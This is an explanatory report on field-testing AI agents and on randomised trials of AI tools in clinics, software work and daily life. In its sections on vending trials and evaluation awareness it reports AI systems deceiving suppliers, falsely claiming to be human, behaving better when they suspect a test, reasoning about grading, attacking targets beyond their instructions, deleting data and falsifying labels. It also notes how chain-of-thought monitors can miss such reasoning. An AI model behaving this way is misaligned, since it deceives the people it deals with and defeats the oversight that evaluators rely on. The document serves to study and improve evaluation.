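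A simulation lets evaluators give every model the same starting conditions and observe cheating without anyone losing money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The models might treat real suppliers differently, particularly if they recognise that the simulation is a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

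### The same business with real customers

Project Vend's shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to help with harmful ones, but it lost money.

Most of the losses came from conversations with employees. One jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius sold the cubes at a loss. Employees also persuaded it to issue discount codes, then used those codes to get other prices reduced. Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of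 a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

None of this could have happened in Vending-Bench, where customers respond to the price and can't haggle, joke or compare notes. They also can't offer helpful ideas, whereas an employee suggested that Claudius take orders in advance, and it did.

Parts of the live trial were still simulated. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and nobody told it that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler. At the end of March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know why this happened. It notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, but it has not shown that the deception caused the episode.

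The customers weren't typical either. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that customers usually tried to trick each agent several times a day, which provided free red teaming but made the tests somewhat less realistic. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and another promised a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar.

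Andon Labs intervened regularly. Human reviewers stopped one agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer with an imaginary million-dollar budget. Such checks protect outsiders, but the trial then measures the agent together with the people who step in. Even with that help, none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

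The trials of 2026 moved beyond offices full of AI specialists. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results appeared in December, has the clearest design. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, card payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could not get human help or contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

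All 15 businesses lost money. A service called Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service.

An agent that did nothing for 77 hours would have lost nothing and won. Ranking by profit over such a short period rewards caution, because the costs of starting a business come before the income. The ranking also rests on five businesses per model. The loss on funeral programs alone lowers one model's average by

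503 / 5 = $101,

which is more than the winner's whole average loss. And because no people started businesses under the same rules, the trial can't show whether the agents did badly. Many human founders would also have little to show after three days.

Vending-Bench, the original simulation, gives every product a normal level of sales, so an agent with stock and sensible prices will find buyers. The trial exposes this as an assumption, because a new website may have no visitors. A simulated shop without legal terms also wouldn't reveal that an agent refuses to accept them.

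### A café and a shop

Two of Andon Labs' other trials have lasted longer. In April 2026, it put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human staff to make the coffee. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that after about a month the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. The agent had arranged the electricity and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the staff to make sandwiches. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Willison (2026) adds that the agent bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the oven, where they would probably have exploded. Start-up costs may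 explain much of the early loss, but the reported totals don't separate them from waste.

In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, and forecast a profit within three months. But in September, several months after the opening, the news site SFGate found the store without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

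Luna also hired staff, and it recommended dismissing one worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs kept the final decision. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) says that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, and Fortune (2026) reports that the store's workers are employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay. These protections are reasonable, but they prevent the trial from showing how workers would fare under an AI manager whose decisions nobody checked.

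In the offices, agents lost money mainly because customers talked them into bad deals. In the café and the shop, the reported problems were forgotten orders and a lack of buyers. The difference may be due to the café and shop serving ordinary customers, who have less interest in tricking an AI, but the models and businesses were also different.

### What one shop can show

A shop that runs once has only one history, and Vending-Bench shows how misleading this can be. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs and o3-mini in four of five. If Backlund and Petersson had run each model once, the chance of seeing o3-mini's business grow and Sonnet's fail to grow would have been about

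0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

They would have had reason to prefer the model with the much lower average about one time in three. These rates are rough because they come from only five runs, but a live trial usually includes only one run.

It is also hard to establish why an agent's performance changes during a field test. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that its shopkeeping agent, Claudius, largely stopped having loss-making weeks as the shop expanded to New York and London. In the meantime, Anthropic had switched to newer models, given Claudius better tools and instructions, and added a second agent as its chief executive. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

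Anthropic credits much of the business's improvement to a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It suspects that the business improved despite the chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic had several machines in three cities, so it could have tested the chief executive's effect by turning it on and off in randomly chosen weeks. The other changes would then have affected both conditions about equally.

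New customers soon exposed weaknesses that the improved figures had not shown. Anthropic handed control to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test the set-ups from both phases. Futurism reports that an agent there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The earlier profit came from colleagues who had lost interest in the game, so it was weak evidence of how the system would cope with people new to it.

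Live trials are better at finding failures than at measuring how often they occur. In the second phase, an employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. One incident can't show whether the agents would agree 5% or 95% of the time. To estimate the rate, evaluators could restore the conversation up to the employee's request and have the agents respond to it 100 times with simulated tools, so that no contract took effect. They could then repeat the test with a newer model.

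## Models that can tell a test from real use

Restoring an old conversation and running it 100 times gives a useful estimate only if the agent behaves as it would with a real customer. NIST's field testers knew they were being recorded, which may have changed their behaviour. Language models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In some recent models, this is common enough to make test results hard to interpret.

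### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers measure separately whether a model can recognise a test when asked, whether it raises the possibility unprompted in its chain of thought, and whether its conclusion changes its behaviour. A model may recognise a test when asked but never consider the question while it works. It may also behave differently because of its conclusion without mentioning it.

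Only a change in behaviour directly biases a result. Suppose a meal planner proposes an unsafe dish in 4% of the conversations it takes for real and 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 60% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.2%,

which is little more than half the rate in conversations it takes for real. But if the planner made the same number of mistakes either way, the evaluator would get the right answer even if it recognised every test.

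### How often GPT-5.2 recognised a test

Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of material from GPT-5.2: real ChatGPT conversations, replays of its own conversations, and traditional tests. Some tests measured mathematical or coding ability. Others were alignment tests, which check whether a model still behaves as intended when a scenario gives it a reason to deceive or cheat.

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it was real or a test. Two monitors searched the original model's chain of thought. One looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for "metagaming". *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines this as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about how its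 answer will be scored, even if it never reaches a conclusion about whether it is in a test.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. The detector did about as well on OpenAI's private tests as on public ones, so memorization of well-known benchmarks alone can't explain its performance. Metagaming rates varied much more across the groups. It appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, and less often in tests of ability.

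The detector had an easier task than the working model because the detector could read the finished conversation and had a specific thing to look for. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of the runs in either group, although the detector could recognise nearly all of them. Either the question of whether it was being tested usually did not arise while GPT-5.2 was working, or it arose without appearing in the chain of thought.

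Many of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from people who were casually trying out the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork, so their requests did resemble tests. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, about 98% of the conversations that a detector this accurate labelled as tests would be real, because real conversations are far more common. If a model behaved better whenever it suspected a test, it would do so in about one real conversation in twenty.

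For the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use, so the detector would have labelled at most 14% of replays as tests. This is good evidence that replay avoids most of the usual cues, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model has to continue an older model's conversations, and the older model's style might seem unfamiliar. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 offer some reassurance. When it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, a grader found stated awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 after release.

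### What gives a test away

When Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning, they found that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". An invented prompt for the meal planner shows several such cues together:

> You are MealBot, an AI assistant. The user, Alex, has a life-threatening peanut allergy. Your supervisor has told you to promote satay this week. Recommend one dish for Alex and write only its name in answer.txt.

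Everything relevant is in one paragraph and almost nothing irrelevant is. The danger is explicit, an instruction conflicts with it, and the required answer would be convenient for a computer to score. A more natural version might read:

> ok thursday. something thai? sam's coming so same thing as last time with the nuts. i finish at 6 so nothing that takes ages

Here the example is unlike an exam question because the allergy is in an earlier message, the user doesn't say why it matters, and half the text is about the time.

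The natural version also tests something slightly different. A planner that recommends satay to Alex has ignored a warning, whereas one that recommends it for Sam may have lost track of a message from Monday. If the planner does worse on the second prompt, evaluators can't tell whether it did better on the first because it recognised a test or because the first was easier. To isolate the effect of test awareness, they have to keep the scenario the same and change only whether the model believes it is a test.

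### Experiments on changed behaviour

*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them while it worked through test scenarios. According to the model's system card, it misbehaved more in some cases, which suggests that awareness of being tested had made it behave better than it otherwise would. However, if the same patterns also help a model recognise suspicious requests, suppressing them could increase misbehaviour even in a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

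Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found an effect in the same direction. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated and less common when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who work at Apollo and OpenAI, report that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" causally affected how often OpenAI's o3 misbehaved.

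During one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, to improve the model's abilities. It came before any safety training and included no alignment scenarios. In one scenario, metagaming kept increasing while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend. Thinking about how a task will be scored is probably useful for many kinds of task, so training may encourage it even when nobody intends this.

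More metagaming did not always mean better behaviour. In one scenario, o3 answered a private survey about upgrades to its abilities, then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that would refuse the upgrades if the answers showed too much interest in power. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about oversight and about what the test might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the evaluators want. It might conclude that they are checking whether it follows instructions, when the right response is to refuse.

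### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Recent models mention tests more often, even in replays of real work. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original records was 0.76%, but those records came from several models, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the replay. OpenAI also reports that metagaming was almost equally common in real and replayed tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the gap in evaluation awareness unless the two monitors count different things.

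Astra also behaved better in the replays. A monitor flagged 34 of its runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown signs of it. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Astra showed awareness in about 5,205 tasks. For awareness to account for the whole improvement, it would have to have prevented 39 further flags in those tasks, a rate of

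39 / 5,205 = 0.75%.

That is about eleven times Astra's rate in the other tasks, even if all 34 of its flags came from those tasks. The tasks that made Astra suspicious might also have been more tempting, but they would have to have been much more tempting to explain the difference. Neither argument rules out that Astra recognised other replays without saying so.

OpenAI's alignment tests are harder to interpret. In one, the model attempts difficult hacking exercises and can also reach a honeypot, a system it has no permission to attack, which the evaluators planted to see whether it would break the rules. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Astra never tried to attack the honeypot, while Sol did so most of the time. The post argues that the situation is contrived and that Astra probably recognised this, because it reasoned about its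 grading in at least half the runs.

But a model can recognise that it is being tested without recognising what the test is for. OpenAI found that Astra's metagaming in this test was largely about whether the exercise was impossible by design, while Sol also reasoned about the honeypot. Yet Sol was the model that usually didn't leave the honeypot alone. This doesn't show that Astra would leave such a system alone in real use, but it weakens the argument that awareness explains the difference between the two models.

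To separate such cases, OpenAI now also measures "oversight gaming". It counts a run only if the model appears to act on its reasoning about oversight in a way that would undermine the meaning of the result. This comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour, but a monitor still has to infer the cause from the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not establish causation. Researchers can establish it with an experiment that changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

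Apollo tested Astra for three days in six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Astra stated that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest effort. In one scenario, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because of Astra's awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo had already cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

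The trend continued with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore reads similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse. That reading is right if awareness makes this model behave better in tests, as it did in the 2025 experiments on older models. If awareness doesn't affect the model's behaviour, similar scores mean similar behaviour.

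### Awareness that makes a model look worse

A model that believes nothing is real may also be more reckless than usual. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which other language models simulated every tool and website. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

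Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, the test exaggerates the danger to real ones. The institute says it doesn't yet know how much this suspicion affected Astra's actions. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. A model's belief that its environment is simulated therefore does little to protect outsiders, since the belief may be false.

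### What models leave unsaid

Most of these rates depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought, which can understate its awareness. In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in o3's ability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether safety training taught o3 to behave well for the intended reasons or to stop mentioning the test. o3 also used odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work, which people identified only after extensive reading. A monitor that looks only for words like "test" or "evaluation" would miss such passages.

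Rates of stated awareness can also overestimate how often awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. A monitor may mistake ordinary attention to a user's requirements for concern about grading, and a model may mention a test without this affecting its decision. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming by hand in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies, a quarter of the rate that Williams and colleagues' automated monitor found in GPT-5.2's conversations. The samples differ, so false alarms may explain only part of the gap.

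Realistic tests may also become easier to recognise as models improve. When GPT-5.4 judged simulated coding tasks, it did little better than guess, picking the wrong version about half the time. In the Astra replays, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked wrongly in 42.6% of pairs. The model doing the tasks had also changed, so the better judge may not explain the drop in errors. Evaluators could find out by showing the same pairs to both judges. Unless they repeat such checks with each new model, they may keep relying on a simulation that newer models can recognise.

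## Randomised trials in clinics, workplaces and daily life

When a model checks real patients' notes in a working clinic, there is no simulation for it to detect. But researchers can see only what happened to the patients, not what would have happened without the model. In a randomised trial, they estimate the difference the model made by randomly choosing who gets the AI and comparing those people with the rest.

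### Why watching users is not enough

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends or fictional characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being. The chatbots may have taken time away from friends, but people who were already losing touch with friends may have turned to chatbots, or something like a divorce may have led to both the chatbot companionship and the lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rest on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

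Comparing users with non-users can even make a useless product look good. Suppose a meal planner has no effect on kitchen accidents. Careful cooks have an accident in 1% of weeks and careless cooks in 3%. If 80% of the planner's users are careful, compared with 40% of other people, the accident rates are

users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

others: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% = 2.2%.

The planner seems to prevent more than a third of accidents. Comparing careful cooks only with other careful cooks may not make the comparison fair, because carefulness is hard to measure and the groups may differ in ways nobody has thought of. If a coin flip decides who gets the planner, both groups will have roughly the same share of careful cooks and every other kind of person. Chance will still leave some differences, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the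 true effect in 95% of trials.

The people who don't get the AI form the control group. Without a control group, a clinic might introduce an AI tool, see 98% of its patients recover and credit the tool, even though 98% would have recovered without it.

### A second opinion at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients, often with no senior colleague to consult. A tool called AI Consult checks their work. Each time an officer finishes part of a patient's record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means it found a moderate one, which the officer can choose to read about. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but may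 ignore it.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest, heard a sign of a heart defect and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed it. Njeri says she would have missed the defect without the alert. Her account is an example of how the tool can help a patient, but it doesn't show how often the tool helps or how often its alerts mislead clinical officers.

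Both studies at Penda randomly assigned clinicians, rather than individual patients, to have the tool or not, and each patient belonged to the same group as their clinician. If patients had been assigned individually, a clinician who learned something from the tool with one patient would still know it when treating a patient in the control group. Statisticians call this design cluster assignment, with each clinician's patients forming a cluster. Its drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients of 90 different clinicians.

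### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examines Penda's introduction of the tool between January and April 2025. At each of 15 clinics, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The model still checked the notes of clinicians without the tool but showed them no alerts, so the researchers could see how often it would have raised one.

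A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results come from the period after the first month:

| Type of error | Reduction after the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) |
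| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) |

Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100 visits. If that is a 12.7% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool (7.2 / 0.127) and 49% with it, so they used a strict standard.

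The larger effect on treatment after the first month coincided with a campaign by Penda. Managers explained the tool, coached clinicians who ignored its alerts, and told each clinician how they ranked among colleagues. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the control group would have. Their rate later fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. The results show the effect of the tool and the campaign together. A clinic that only switched the tool on might get results closer to those of the first month.

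The physicians also graded notes rather than the consultations themselves. AI Consult flags missing information, such as vital signs, so it can improve a clinician's notes without changing the care. When two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement usually makes a real effect look smaller. GPT-4.1's grades for the same kinds of errors showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. It may have graded more consistently, or it may have been biased towards notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

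When Penda called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

### What happened to the patients

The second study was designed to measure patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Fifty-two of the officers had the tool. Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after their visit, and this time they lost touch with only about 1% of them. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, then decided whether the treatment had failed. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient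 came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Agweyu and colleagues compare the groups with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio below 1 means that the event was less common with the tool. The ratios in this table take account of differences between clinics and between officers:

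| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Better rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Better rating for completeness of the notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |

The first row seems to contradict the raw figures. Without adjustment, the odds ratio for treatment failure is

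(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08,

which slightly favours the control group. The likely reason is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose that a tool lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3% at a clinic with very sick patients and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If 70% of the patients with the tool attend the first clinic, but only 30% of those without it, the overall rates are

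with the tool: 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 0.75% = 2.3%

without it: 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%.

The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful overall. Adjustment is meant to correct for this, so the adjusted figure is probably the better guide. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" that Michigan Public reported is a fall in the adjusted odds. Before adjustment, the tool's patients had more failures. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

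The safety findings were mostly reassuring. There were 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths in the trial, and independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of them. The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as unsafe and inappropriate. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The interval for the odds of hospitalisation or death ranges from a 70% fall to a near doubling.

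Officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs about equally well, and patients were equally satisfied. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, a saving larger than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. But the researchers decided to examine spending only after seeing the trial's data, and they did not count the costs of building and maintaining the tool.

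### When better decisions do not show up in outcomes

For the tool to help a patient, the model has to detect a problem, the officer has to act on the alert, and that action has to improve the patient's health. The trial can measure the benefit only if it appears before follow-up ends.

Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the red-alert cases the panel examined, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Most of the advice was sound, so better use of the same tool might have produced a larger effect.

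Most errors probably had no consequence that the researchers could detect. In the first study, the physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the second. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, notes that many conditions in primary care get better on their own. Even if every failure resulted from an error, and the tool prevented harmful and harmless errors alike, 12.7% fewer treatment errors would prevent only

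0.02 × 0.127 = 0.0025,

or 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients. That is well within the trial's interval of 13 fewer to one more. The two studies are therefore compatible. The tool may have improved treatment just as much as the first study suggests without producing a difference that the second could detect, because Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%.

Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short. If Njeri had diagnosed the boy with a cold and sent him home, he might well have felt better 14 days later, and a caller would have recorded no treatment failure despite his undetected heart defect. The benefits of controlling blood pressure or diabetes, such as preventing a stroke, can take years to appear. A longer trial might also reveal harms, such as officers gradually losing skills because they rely on the tool.

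Health officials deciding whether to buy the tool can reasonably conclude that it improves notes and written treatment plans, and that it showed no sign of causing harm in 9,347 visits. They can't tell from the trial whether it makes patients healthier. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, estimates that finding out would take a study of about 139,000 people, and the team decided not to extend the trial. The clinics were urban and private, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work regularly. A rural clinic with more errors to prevent might benefit more, or it might lack the medicines and tests that the tool recommends.

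### Software developers who thought they were faster

In software development, researchers can measure the outcome within hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Each developer therefore served as their own control, and both conditions included fast and slow developers.

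The developers had to define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. This mattered because earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), so a survey of the developers would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

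The slowdown is now of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and Becker and colleagues tested them only on projects that the developers knew extremely well. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The gap between perceived and measured speed may persist with newer models, because it concerns how people judge their own work. It is a good reason to be cautious about Penda's survey, in which every responding clinician with AI Consult said it had improved their care.

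### Who will agree to work without AI?

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. The estimates now leaned towards a speed-up. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal of AI's effect because developers increasingly refused to work without it.

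Some developers would not join a METR study that made them do half their tasks without AI, especially as METR had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of five tasks and seven hours on each of the other five, for a total of 40 hours out of 100, or 40%. If the developer holds back four of the tasks with the larger saving, the trial covers only six tasks, and AI saves 12 hours out of 60, or 20%. Random assignment still allows a fair estimate for those six tasks, but they no longer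 represent the developer's work.

When developers abandon tasks after random assignment, the two conditions stop being comparable. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people without AI give up mainly on the hardest tasks, the remaining no-AI tasks are easier, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

Measurements of task time were also becoming unreliable, because developers often worked on another task while waiting for an AI agent and found it hard to say how long either had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the raw estimates suggest, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

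METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part, but they would cover less ordinary work. If METR chose the tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the need to choose which tasks to submit, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would join.

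### Chatbots in daily life

Researchers have also run trials on whether chatbots affect loneliness and well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever the person liked).

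On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbot use caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study. But this part of the study has the same weakness as the Character.AI survey, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to use it for longer.

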